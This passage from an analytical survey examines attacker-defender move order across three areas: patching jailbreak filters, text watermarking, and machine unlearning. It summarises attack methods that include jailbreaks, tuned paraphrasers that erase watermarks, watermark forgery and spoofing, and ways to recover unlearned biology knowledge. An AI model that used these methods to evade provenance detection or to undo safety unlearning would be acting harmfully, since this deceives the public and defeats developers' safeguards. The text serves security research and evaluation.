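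The updated filter cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new prompts that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on altered versions of the strategies. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was 12% without the extra prompts and about 1.3% with them. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

These results show how well a filter generalizes from one example, but the defender still moved last. Peng and colleagues chose the altered strategies themselves, for example by replacing a Caesar cipher with Morse code, and no attacker searched for weaknesses in the updated filter. They warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways around it. They also assume that the company can recognize a successful jailbreak after the fact, which it must do before it can patch the attack.

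Companies have since automated much of this work. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates the guardrail sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The system monitors live traffic for new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmful request. After staff confirm a problem, language models write about 4,000 training examples, and the system retrains the guardrail and tests it for remaining mistakes. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over.

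Ming and colleagues note that new attack variants appear daily, so even this system is only about as fast as the attackers. It also needs examples before it can start. It alerts staff to a group of unusual conversations only once the group contains at least 30, and some of those conversations may already have caused harm.

When the defender updates more slowly, attackers still move second. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defense that searches for new research papers and jailbreak datasets on a schedule the operator sets, such as weekly or monthly. The defense can learn from attacks on other companies before anyone tries them on the system it protects. But an attacker who writes a new prompt today can use it until the next update, or longer if nobody publishes the attack.

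A company can also respond by banning the account behind an attack. The weakness remains, but the attacker gets fewer attempts. If a company banned each account after ten suspicious queries (an invented figure), the 800-query search that Nasr and colleagues ran could need 80 accounts. Whether that stops an attacker depends on how much a new account costs and whether the company can recognize a returning user. Bans don't prevent an attack that works on the first try, or one by an outsider who plants instructions in a web page without having an account.

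### How many rounds of repair are enough?

A company that keeps finding and fixing attacks might eventually have none left to fix. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* that this happens under three conditions, and they calculate how long it takes.

- In every round, the company has at least a probability ε of finding each attack that still works, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
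- The company repairs every attack it finds before the next round.
- Later updates never undo a repair.

A given attack survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of the N attacks survives can't be greater than the sum of their individual chances:

P(some attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)^t ≤ N e^(−εt)

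The last step uses the fact that 1 − ε is never greater than e^(−ε). To make the chance of a surviving attack at most δ, the company needs N e^(−εt) ≤ δ, which gives

t ≥ ln(N/δ) / ε

With 1,000 attacks, a 1% chance of finding each one per round and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the result is ln(20,000)/0.01 = 990.3, so 991 rounds are enough, or about 2.7 years at one round a day. The rounds don't have to be independent, because the first condition already allows for everything that has happened before.

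| Number of attacks | Chance of finding each per round | Rounds for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 991 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 1,682 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 9,904 |

Having a thousand times as many attacks adds only 70% to the time, but attacks that are ten times harder to find take ten times as long. Most of the time is spent finding the last few attacks. If each attack has exactly a 1% chance of being found in each round, about 366 of the 1,000 attacks remain on average after 100 rounds, and about 7 after 500.

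Repairing whole families of attacks is much faster than repairing attacks one at a time. Majumdar and Chavan consider a tester who tries one of the N attacks at random in each round. With 1,000 attacks and a separate repair for each, repairing them all takes about 7,485 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 20 equal families and one repair closes a whole family, it takes about 72. This is a good reason to train a filter on many variations of each attack, as Peng and colleagues did. If a repair works only half the time, and failed repairs do no damage, the company can replace ε with ε/2 in the formula, which raises the 991 rounds to 1,981.

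The guarantee depends on the third condition because a repaired attack has to stay repaired while the company works on the others. Suppose that in each round the company has a 1% chance of finding and repairing each working attack, but updates have a 0.1% chance of making each repaired attack work again. The share of attacks that work then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, so around 91 of the 1,000 attacks still work however long the company continues.

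This condition is hard to meet because fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier safety training. The results in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) are somewhat encouraging, since its guardrail's performance on familiar kinds of prompt varied by only 0.4 percentage points in either direction as it learned new attacks. But that figure doesn't measure whether each newly learned attack stayed blocked after later updates. To check this, Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing list of past attacks and harmless requests, and accepting an update only if the updated system handles every item correctly. Even then, the check covers only the prompts on the list.

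The guarantee also weakens when new attacks become possible, as happens when developers let a model read longer texts or use more tools. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if the list of attacks keeps growing, the company still repairs each one eventually, provided it always has some chance of finding that attack. But there may never be a time when it has repaired all of them. For example, if a company repairs attack number 1 in the first round, number 2 in the second and so on through an endless list, it gets to every attack eventually, yet infinitely many still work after every round. If one new attack appears per round and the company has a 1% chance per round of finding each one, about 100 attacks work at any given time in the long run, and an attacker needs only one.

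The first condition may be the hardest to meet. Nobody can list every attack on a language model, so nobody can measure the smallest chance of finding one. The checkpoint attack on SecAlign showed that a standard search can miss attacks. A company that relied on that search would have had almost no chance of finding them, and 991 rounds of it might not have helped. A company can improve its chances by combining methods such as automated searches, human testers and reports of real incidents, as long as, for each attack, it keeps using at least one method that can find it.

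### Harm that a later response can't undo

Waiting for attacks and learning from them can be a sound strategy. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) studies a defender who divides a budget among the possible routes into a system. In each round, the attacker sees the division before choosing a route. A defender who gradually moves money toward the routes attackers have used eventually keeps the ratio of the attacker's gains to the attacker's costs almost as low as the best fixed division would, even if its designer knew every weakness from the start.

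The result requires that the defender can move the budget without a penalty and that no single attack can be catastrophic. Barth and colleagues give stolen credit card numbers as an example of a loss that a business regrets but survives.

The second condition is also the main limit on patching a language model. Suppose a company needs 20 hours to update its filter, and attackers succeed 30 times an hour until then (both figures invented). That makes 600 successful attacks before the update takes effect. This may be tolerable if each one produces an insulting message, but if a single success gives someone working instructions for a weapon, the company has already failed by the time it starts to respond. For harms as severe as this, a test should measure the attacker's success against the safeguard before it is patched.

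Many kinds of misuse fall between these extremes. Peng and colleagues point out that a response is more valuable if the attacker needs a long series of answers, because the company can cut off access partway through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates this situation. In its simulation, inexperienced attackers start projects at different times, and then someone discovers a universal jailbreak that the developer can't fix. The developer can still keep the risk low by restricting access to the model quickly enough. This depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak in time and on the attackers still needing the model at that point.

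A developer who has released a model's weights can't restrict access, because users already have their own copies. A single reply or action can also be impossible to undo. A company can close an account in seconds, but it can't take back a private document that its agent has emailed to a stranger.

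## Who moves last in watermarking?

In watermarking, the provider embeds a mark in the text, an attacker alters the text, and the provider then runs a detector. Once a user has copied an essay out of a chatbot, the provider can no longer change the mark in it. Moving last helps the provider only if it can adjust the detector to what the attacker did.

### The green-list test

A language model writes one token at a time and usually has several plausible candidates for each. In a green-list watermark, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before each token, and the model makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but the detector has the key, so it can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, give the usual test:

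z = (g − p₀T) / √(T p₀(1 − p₀))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and p₀ is the share of green tokens in human writing. The score z is how many standard deviations the green count is above the count expected by chance. A threshold of 2.33 flags about 1% of human texts by mistake.

In a hypothetical text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary green, chance would give 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the watermarked text has 140 green tokens, z = 40/7.07 = 5.66, and the detector flags it easily. If someone rewords the text and 114 green tokens remain, z = 14/7.07 = 1.98, and the text passes as human.

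The result also depends on the text's length and the threshold. A 400-token text with the same 57% share of green tokens would score 2.8, so the detector would catch it. A provider willing to flag 5% of human texts could lower the threshold to 1.64 and catch the 200-token text too.

How much the attacker needs to edit depends on how the watermark chooses its lists. Some watermarks use one fixed list. Others use the token or tokens just before each token to choose its list, so replacing one token also changes the lists for those just after it. Suppose the attacker replaces 20% of the tokens at random, and every token whose list has changed is green half the time.

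| What the list depends on (invented example) | Expected green tokens of 200 | z |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one fixed list) | 132 | 4.53 |
| The previous token | 126 | 3.62 |
| The previous four tokens | 113 | 1.85 |

A fixed list easily survives this edit, but an attacker who learns the list can get below the threshold by swapping just 24 green tokens for red ones. The attacker can also fill new text with green tokens so that the detector attributes it to the model.

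### The classical hiding game

Information theorists analyzed this contest long before chatbots. Moulin and O'Sullivan (2003), in *Information-theoretic analysis of information hiding*, describe a hider who embeds a message in host data, such as an image, and an attacker who alters the result to destroy the message. Both have a distortion limit. The hider must not visibly damage the host, and the attacker has to leave something worth using. The value of the game is the hiding capacity, the highest rate at which the hider can get messages through reliably. Liu and Li (2026), in *One-Shot Information Hiding and Compound Wiretap Channels*, restate it as

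C = max_Q min_A [ I(U; Y | K) − I(U; S | K) ]

Q is the hider's embedding rule and A is the attack. S is the host data, Y is the altered signal, and K is information the hider and the decoder share, such as a key. U is the codeword that carries the message, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term is how much the decoder can learn about the codeword after the attack, and the second is how much is lost by fitting the codeword to the host.

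The hider commits first in this formula, but Moulin and O'Sullivan also assume that the decoder knows which attack took place. Topak, Voloshynovskiy and colleagues (2005) object that decoders rarely know this in practice. Liu and Li explain that the assumption is reasonable for a very long signal, because the hider can reserve a negligible part of it for symbols the decoder already knows, and the decoder can tell from the damage to those symbols what the attacker did. A few paragraphs of text are too short to reserve symbols this way.

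*The Gaussian Watermarking Game*, by Cohen and Lapidoth, shows that the capacity drops to zero if the attacker's distortion limit applies only on average. Moulin and Wang (2004) explain in *Capacity and Random-Coding Exponents for Channel Coding with Side Information* that the attacker can then destroy the signal with some fixed probability and otherwise leave it alone. An evaluator of text watermarks should therefore check the quality of each reworded text, since a good average could hide some ruined ones.

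Cohen and Lapidoth also found that limiting the attacker to adding noise makes the capacity look higher than it is. This is the same mistake as testing a filter on a weak set of attacks.

### Three orders of play

Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, compare three orders for these moves. They study systems that transmit meaning instead of exact symbols, but the comparison applies to watermarks generally. Let J(θ, φ, A) measure how well the mark gets through with embedding rule θ, detector φ and attack A. A higher J is better for the provider, unlike a higher attack success rate.

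- The hider goes first, fixing both the embedding rule and the detector: J₁ = max_{θ,φ} min_A J
- The hider fixes the embedding rule, the attacker responds, and the hider then picks the detector: J₂ = max_θ min_A max_φ J
- The attacker goes first, and the hider picks both the embedding rule and the detector in response: J₃ = min_A max_{θ,φ} J

These values satisfy J₁ ≤ J₂ ≤ J₃. A provider that picks its detector after the attack can still pick the one it would have fixed beforehand, so J₂ is at least J₁. The minimax inequality, applied to the embedding rule and the attack, gives J₂ ≤ J₃. In Huo and Xiang's model, the attacker's distortion limit depends on the embedding rule, so an attacker who goes first may use only attacks within the limit for every rule, which can only raise J₃ further.

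An invented example with two embedding rules, two detectors and two attacks shows how far apart the values can be.

| Share of marked texts detected (invented) | Attack A1 | Attack A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule E1, detector D1 | 90% | 30% |
| Rule E1, detector D2 | 20% | 70% |
| Rule E2, detector D1 | 40% | 95% |
| Rule E2, detector D2 | 60% | 20% |

If the provider fixes both the embedding rule and the detector before the attack, its best choice is E2 with D1, which detects at least 40%. If it can pick the detector after the attack, it detects at least 70% with E1 and at least 60% with E2. If the attacker goes first, the provider detects at least 90%. The order of moves therefore changes both the detection rate and which embedding rule is better. A provider that wrongly expects to adapt its detector later would choose E1 and could end up detecting 30%.

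Huo and Xiang consider J₁ the most realistic, because the sender and receiver have to design their system together before an attacker can see its output. I think J₁ is also the right default for a deployed text watermark. The provider can improve its detector at any time and run it on old texts, but it usually doesn't know whether or how someone altered a particular text.

J₂ applies when an attack leaves a visible trace. Some watermark detectors process text sentence by sentence and lose most of their signal if an attacker deletes the punctuation. A provider that receives text without punctuation can recognize the attack and switch to a detector that processes fixed blocks of words. J₂ also applies to the classical game, because giving the decoder knowledge of the attack is equivalent to choosing the decoder after the attack.

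For long signals, the difference between J₁ and J₂ can disappear. Cohen and Lapidoth proved that in their game the capacity is no lower when the decoder has no information about the attack, but it matters a great deal whether the attacker knows the embedding rule. Liu and Li reach Moulin and O'Sullivan's capacity for long signals with a decoder that has no information about the attack. For short signals, Liu and Li's bound on the error grows with the number of substantially different attacks the decoder must handle.

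### Rewording without access to the detector

An attacker who rewords a marked text usually can't check whether the rewording worked, because only the provider has the key. *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2025) found that attackers can overcome this by practicing on text they watermark themselves. The attacker in the study knows the watermarking algorithm but has no access to the provider's model or detector and no sample of its marked text.

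The attacker generates random keys and uses them to watermark text written by an open model. A second open model rewords each text several times. Since the attacker knows the keys, it can check which rewordings escape detection, and it scores them for quality. It then trains the rewording model on pairs, teaching it to prefer good rewordings that escaped over ones that failed. Collecting 7,000 training examples took less than five hours on one graphics processor, training took about two more, and the total cost was under $10.

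Diaa and colleagues tested four watermarks with a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text. In text from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the tuned rewording model evaded detection at least 96.6% of the time on the watermark it was trained against, and at least 94.3% on watermarks not used in its training. They also compared the rewording model with simpler attacks on one watermark, Exp, in text from a 70-billion-parameter model.

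| Attack on Exp | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Swapped words, synonyms or contractions | Under 20% |
| Llama 2 7B, untuned | 61.8% |
| ChatGPT 3.5, untuned | 86.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned on a different watermark | 90.9% to 97.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned on Exp | 97.3% |

Most of the attack's improvement comes from training against any watermark, and knowing the particular design adds little. A provider that kept its algorithm secret would therefore gain almost no protection from this attack. Diaa and colleagues suggest that the training carries over because all four watermarks work on individual tokens, so a watermark that works differently might resist the attack better.

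One sample text was 82% green as the model wrote it, 64% green after untuned rewording and 51% green after tuned rewording, which is close to chance if half the vocabulary is green. Longer texts help the provider less against tuned rewording than against a weak attack. At around 500 tokens, human writing would score as high as a typical untuned rewording 10% of the time, and as high as a typical tuned rewording 40% of the time.

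The tuned models also kept the text's quality, as graded by a language model, though Diaa and colleagues warn that such grades are noisy. The attacker reworded each of the provider's texts only once. With access to the detector, it could keep trying until a rewording went undetected. Diaa and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and others that, under certain conditions, an attacker who can judge quality and make small random changes can remove any watermark.

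### An attacker who reads the design

An attacker can defeat a watermark by erasing the mark or by forging it. Carmona and colleagues study an attacker who reads the published design before choosing between the two. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assume the attacker knows everything except the key. The attacker also has marked texts from the model but no access to the detector.

The attacker looks for what determines the watermark's lists of favored words. If the lists depend on several preceding tokens, the same combination rarely recurs, so the attacker can't learn the lists, but rewording the text changes which lists apply. If there is one fixed list, or one list for each preceding token, the attacker sees each list used many times and can count which words are unusually common in marked text, then write new text that favors them.

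To measure forgery, Carmona and colleagues count how often the detector accepts a forged text when it is set to accept 5% of ordinary texts by mistake. To measure erasure, they use the AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a random marked text a higher score than a random unmarked one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses. The signal lost is

1 − (AUROC after the attack − 0.5) / (AUROC before the attack − 0.5)

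The table shows the best forgery and the most damaging edit for each watermark. SynthID, Google's watermark, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and uses the key to decide which candidate token wins a series of pairwise contests. KGW is the original green-list design, and Unigram uses one fixed green list. SIR derives its lists from the meaning of the preceding text. KeyedLex is Carmona and colleagues' own watermark.

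| Watermark | Forgeries accepted, OPT-1.3B | Signal lost, OPT-1.3B | Forgeries accepted, Mistral-7B | Signal lost, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID | 6% | 66% | 9% | 68% |
| KGW, several preceding tokens | 5% | 93% | 7% | 80% |
| KGW, one preceding token | 94% | 37% | 90% | 41% |
| SIR | 87% | 25% | 94% | 22% |
| Unigram | 100% | 15% | 100% | 18% |
| KeyedLex | 33% | 53% | 56% | 60% |

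An evaluator who tested only forgery would conclude that SynthID is safe, since 6% is about the detector's normal error rate. An evaluator who tested only erasure would prefer Unigram. An attacker who reads the design before choosing a method defeats both watermarks.

KeyedLex is designed to resist both rewording and forgery. It has four secret green lists, and the grammar of each sentence determines which list the model uses for the next one. Rewording changes a sentence's words more often than its grammar. The detector also doesn't need to know which list was used, because it compares every sentence with all four and treats the grammar only as a hint. Telling the forger how KeyedLex groups sentences raised the forger's success rate only from 30% to 33%.

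Deleting the punctuation removes about half of KeyedLex's signal. A detector that reads blocks of 20 tokens instead of sentences keeps 96% of the signal, but it accepts 54% of forgeries instead of 30%. A provider could use the block detector only on texts without punctuation, but forgers who knew this could leave out the punctuation too.

The test also somewhat favors KeyedLex. The rewording model that damaged it most, from Diaa and colleagues, was tuned against Unigram. Nobody tuned one against KeyedLex, so an attacker who did might erase more than 53%.

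### Two scales and two margins

Carmona and colleagues rank each watermark by the worse of its two numbers. They acknowledge that the numbers are on different scales, since one is a share of forged texts and the other a share of lost signal. It is fair to compare KeyedLex's 53% with SynthID's 66% because both measure erasure, but a comparison of either with Unigram's 100% for forgery is much harder to interpret.

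A modest loss of signal can also let most texts escape detection. Suppose the detector was perfect before the attack and its scores for marked and unmarked texts afterward follow bell curves of equal width. Unigram's 15% loss then leaves an AUROC of 0.925. The detector would catch about 39% of the reworded texts if its threshold were set to flag 1% of human texts. For SynthID, the AUROC would be 0.67 and the detector would catch about 4%. This helps explain how Diaa and colleagues reported evasion rates above 90% while Carmona and colleagues reported much smaller losses.

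The choice of attack also depends on the attacker's goal. A student who wants to pass off a chatbot's essay as human needs only to erase the watermark, while someone who wants to blame a company for text its model never wrote needs to forge one. Only an attacker who wants to discredit the watermark would choose whichever attack is easier. A provider should therefore set a tolerated rate for each attack and calculate two safety margins. For example, it might tolerate 10% of forgeries and a 60% loss of signal (both figures are invented).

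| Safety margin on OPT-1.3B | Forgery | Erasure |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID | +4 points | −6 points |
| Unigram | −90 points | +45 points |
| KeyedLex | −23 points | +7 points |

Each of the three watermarks fails on one type of error. A provider that mainly fears false accusations would choose SynthID, even though Carmona and colleagues rank KeyedLex higher.

### What the attacker can access, and what is left of the text

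Attacks on watermarks also differ in how much access they need, so their success rates aren't always comparable. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the information they use. Some need only the marked text, while others also need the user's original prompt, repeated queries to the provider's model, or the model's scores for each possible token. It tests five general erasure attacks on six watermarks and three models, and checks whether a grading model still finds each altered text acceptable. These are the results for KGW on Llama 3.1 8B.

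| Attack | What it uses besides the marked text | Mark removed | Mark removed and quality acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIPPER, a rewording model | Nothing | 78% | 63% |
| Asking a language model to rewrite the text | Nothing | 67% | 57% |
| SIRA, which rewrites suspicious passages | A separate model to find them | 82% | 42% |
| RW, which searches through many rewrites | The original prompt | 61% | 35% |
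| SA, which edits single tokens | The prompt and the model's token scores | 46% | 26% |

The SIRA attack removes the watermark most often, but it ranks third when the text also has to be usable. It drops partly because the removal rate covers only texts that the detector flagged before the attack, while the rate that includes usability covers all texts. On prompts from a standard collection of web text, simply asking a language model for a rewrite did best on average across all six watermarks when quality counted too.

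SA has the most access but the worst results. Like the standard search's failure against SecAlign, this shows that access alone doesn't make an attack strong.

Access matters more for forgery, because the forger has to learn something about the key. The DE-MARK attack does this by querying the provider's model and reading its token scores. In Li and colleagues' tests on the KGW watermark, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of DE-MARK's forgeries, but only 47% to 64% were also of acceptable quality. Providers can make this attack harder by not revealing token scores, but some other methods for learning a watermark need only a collection of watermarked texts.

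### Random keys against forgery

A forger learns the key from many marked texts, so the provider can interfere by changing the key at random. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025), the provider draws one of r keys for each response. The detector tries all r keys and accepts a text as genuine only if it finds exactly one. A forger who learns from a mixture of responses picks up traces of several keys, so a text that triggers two or more is probably forged.

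If each key has the same chance p of appearing in a forged text, independently of the others, the chance of triggering exactly one is

r p (1 − p)^(r−1) ≤ (1 − 1/r)^(r−1)

The right side is the forger's best case, which occurs at p = 1/r. With four keys, it is 0.75³, or about 42%, however many texts the forger has collected. A stronger imitation doesn't help, because raising p above 25% triggers too many keys.

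In the tests, a forgery counted as a success only if the text was also harmful. Forgers who averaged patterns over 10,000 texts succeeded 64% to 87% of the time with a single key, depending on the watermark and the set of requests, and 15% to 26% of the time with four keys. Forgers who instead trained a model on marked texts succeeded 74% to 82% of the time with a single key and 1% to 6% of the time with four. The detector missed 3% of genuine marked texts.

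All of this depends on the forger being unable to sort the texts by key. When Aremu and colleagues gave the forger samples labeled with the right key, it learned to sort new texts with 92% accuracy, and its forgeries succeeded 65% of the time. Without labels, forgers that grouped similar texts still had success rates of 62% against Unigram and 45% against a version of KGW. Unlike a random choice between two jailbreak filters, a random choice of key leaves a permanent trace in the text, so the forger can study old texts for as long as it likes.

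Repeated attempts are also riskier for a forger than for a jailbreaker. A jailbreaker who fails can usually just try again, but a forger without access to the detector has to publish texts without knowing which will pass. If each text has an independent 30% chance of triggering several keys (an invented figure), a forger who publishes ten has a 97% chance that at least one exposes the campaign. Providers still have to be careful about accusing anyone, since a person who combines passages from several genuine responses can also trigger several keys.

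Random keys do little to prevent watermark removal. Aremu and colleagues found that a strengthened version of DIPPER removed the watermark about 90% of the time with one key and 88% with four.

### What providers say about their own watermarks

According to Carmona and colleagues, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark the text their models write and have published explanations of how they do it. Anthropic published its explanation in August 2026, and OpenAI published a report on its watermark, textGrain, in October. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic links its marking to a code of practice under the EU's AI Act and promises that models launched in the EU from August 2, 2026 will support marking from the start.

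Carmona and colleagues place the deployed watermarks in the family whose lists depend on the last few tokens. These watermarks are hard to forge, but rewording erases most of the signal, a weakness they say the providers themselves report. The paper's figures are for SynthID as Google released it, because the exact versions that Anthropic and OpenAI use are not public. The 66% loss is therefore only a rough guide to how well Claude's or ChatGPT's watermark would survive rewording.

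In a passage quoted by Android Authority, Anthropic says its detection key can be used to answer only one question: "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?" The detector can't confirm that a person wrote a text or identify text from another company's model. It also works poorly on short samples, and the watermark is weaker in factual passages, where the model has fewer words to choose from.

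The z-score depends on the length of the text as well as the share of green tokens. If 70% of the tokens are green, a text of 50 tokens scores 2.83, but a text of 30 tokens scores 2.19, which is below the 1% threshold.

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that moderate to heavy editing, or rephrasing by a model without a watermark, would remove Claude's mark. He adds that this could make the text worse, because an editor who doesn't know where the mark is has to change many words. Diaa and colleagues' results suggest that a tuned model can avoid most of that damage. Failing to detect a watermark of this kind is therefore very weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

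A positive result is stronger evidence, but only that the model wrote some of the text. Carmona and colleagues describe an attack called piggyback spoofing, in which an attacker inserts false or harmful sentences into a genuine watermarked text without needing to learn anything about the key. If the attacker adds 20 tokens to the 200-token text from the z-test example, and half of them are green by chance, the z-score falls only from 5.66 to 5.39.

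## Who moves last after a model has been made to forget?

A developer who makes a model forget something usually has no later move, whereas a watermark provider can run its detector after an attack. The developer produces a fixed set of parameters, and whoever tests or attacks the model can then choose a method to suit them. The test results depend on whether the tester may only ask the model questions, may also look inside it, or may train it further.

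Developers use unlearning for privacy and for safety. In the privacy case, a person asks a company to delete their records, and the company wants to remove the traces those records left in its model. Unlearning succeeds here if nobody can tell that the model ever trained on them. In the safety case, the developer wants to remove dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, and succeeds if nobody can get the model to use that knowledge.

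A model can pass one test and fail the other. It may perfectly forget one virology paper but still know the same facts from twenty others. Or it may answer every question about a topic with obvious nonsense, which may make it safe but reveals what the developer removed.

### The membership-inference game

In the privacy tests below, the attacker can query the developer's models but doesn't look inside them or train them further. The strongest attacker also trains many models of its own for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, describe the test as a game:

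1. The developer trains a model, selects some of the training examples (the forget set) and applies an unlearning method to them.
2. The developer flips a fair coin. Depending on the result, the attacker receives either a forgotten example or a similar one that the model never trained on, together with the unlearned model.
3. The attacker guesses which kind of example it is.

The attacker moves last, designing a rule for guessing with knowledge of both the training method and the unlearning method. Blind guessing is right half the time, so an accuracy of 50% means the attacker learned nothing.

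Many earlier tests used one rule for all examples, such as "the model has seen this if its error is low". Hayes and colleagues compared these tests with an attack that has a separate rule for each example. In a hypothetical case, a model's error on a typical photo of a dog is 0.05 if it has forgotten the photo and 0.10 if it never saw it. On an unusual photo, the errors are 2.0 and 3.0. A single threshold classifies at most three of these four correctly, but a separate threshold for each photo classifies all four correctly.

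To build the tailored attack, Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They ran each unlearning method 40 times on each classifier, removing 200 images from one class each time. For every image in that class, they could then compare 128 models that had unlearned it with 128 that had never been trained on it. The attack fits a bell curve to each group's confidence in the correct label and checks which curve better matches the confidence of the model under test.

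Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. The two best unlearning methods reduced the general attack's accuracy to below 55%. The tailored attack's margin over guessing, which is right 50% of the time, was two to three times as large as the general attack's. If the general attack were right 54% of the time, for example, the tailored attack would be right 58% to 62% of the time, and a developer who tolerated up to 55% would accept the model after the general attack but reject it after the tailored one. Both attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the general attack, which needs fewer resources, is still useful for comparing methods.

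The results for language models were worse. Hayes and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 on invented private facts, false answers and random strings, then made it forget them one group at a time. The tailored attack's accuracy stayed above 80% for everything except the random strings. Those became hard to detect after two rounds of unlearning. Further rounds made them easy to detect again, because the model then assigned them a far lower probability than strings it had never seen.

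Hayes and colleagues also tried a defense designed against the tailored attack. It stopped unlearning each random string once the model assigned that string as low a probability as a model that had never seen it would. But unlearning the remaining strings kept changing the model's response to the ones already finished, and the attack was still right more than 75% of the time. Knowing which attack is coming doesn't help a developer much if they can't adjust the model's response to each example separately.

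Few real attackers could train hundreds of comparison models on similar data. Hayes and colleagues accept this, but argue that privacy is a worst-case property and that papers on unlearning rarely specify which attacker they assume. Their attack also may not be the strongest possible. It would do worse against an unlearning method whose confidence scores didn't follow a bell curve, even if the data were no safer.

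### An unlearner who anticipates the auditor

A developer can also take the attacker's response into account while unlearning. Di, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Unlearning*, set this up as a Stackelberg game in which the unlearner leads and an auditor follows. The unlearner solves

min over θ_u of L(D_r; θ_u) + α · M(θ_u, θ_a), subject to θ_a ∈ B(θ_u)

Here θ_u is the unlearned model and L is its error on the retained data D_r. The auditor queries the model and trains a classifier θ_a to tell forgotten examples from unseen ones, and M measures how well the classifier does this. The unlearner uses α to weight the auditor's success relative to the model's accuracy. B(θ_u) is the set of the auditor's best responses to θ_u. This is a bilevel problem because the constraint contains the auditor's own optimization problem.

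To improve the model, the unlearner has to know how the auditor's best classifier would change if the model changed slightly. Di and colleagues calculate this from the mathematical conditions that the best classifier must meet, which is practical for simple classifiers such as a linear support vector machine. Finding the unlearner's best model is computationally intractable in general, so they approximate it.

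The auditor in this game trains one classifier for all examples, which is a general attack in Hayes and colleagues' sense. Even if the auditor can't distinguish a model from one that never saw the data, the model may still fail against attacks tailored to individual examples.

Researchers also use the term "Stackelberg game" for designs with no actual opponent. In *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the leader is a module that removes the data and preserves accuracy, and the follower is a module that adjusts the same parameters to make membership inference harder. The two alternate until the model converges. Both modules belong to the developer, and the attacker is only simulated inside the second one, so a real attacker can still respond to the finished model.

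### An attacker who kept the old answers

In Hayes and colleagues' game, retraining from scratch without the deleted data reduces any attacker to guessing, because the new model treats deleted and unseen examples alike. An attacker who also queried the model before the deletion can do better than guess. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who compares the old and new models' probabilities to sort examples into forgotten, retained and unseen.

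In one test, the developer had split the training data into parts, trained a model on each, and retrained only the models whose parts contained deleted data. This removes the data exactly, yet the attack sorted 95.6% of examples correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. The leak came from the difference between the models before and after unlearning, so a better unlearning method wouldn't have prevented it. Of the three defenses Fu and colleagues tried, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy.

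Deleting some people's data can also expose others. After full retraining, a standard attack recognized 91% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as training data, up from 80% before. That figure doesn't show how often the attack wrongly recognized unseen images, so part of the rise could come from the attack labeling more images as training data overall. But with one unlearning method, Hayes and colleagues' tailored attack also did better on nearly 70% of the retained examples after the unlearning than before.

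### Getting dangerous knowledge back

Safety tests use all three kinds of access. Most of the tests below measure knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that experts chose as a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. RMU, one of the best-known unlearning methods, disturbs the model's internal activity on dangerous topics but not on others.

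Asking questions can be enough to recover some of the knowledge. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues turned 43 of the questions into open-ended ones and had experienced testers talk to an RMU model over several turns. In 240 hours, the testers got answers to 51.2% of the questions. Six automated attacks together got answers to 25.6%, and the best of them alone to 11.6%. The testers could respond to what the model said, but they also had a lot of time, so conversation alone doesn't explain the gap. Most of the testers had no training in biology, and an expert might have recovered more.

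Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) went further in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, assuming that the attacker has the model's parameters and either the original model or a good substitute for it. They compared RMU and a second unlearning method, NPO, with ordinary training to refuse dangerous questions. The original model answered 64.4% of the questions correctly.

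| What the tester did | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the questions normally | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Read answers from the model's inner layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Added an optimized text before the questions | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Cancelled the internal change that unlearning had made | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Trained on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
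| Trained on 10 examples from the retained data | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

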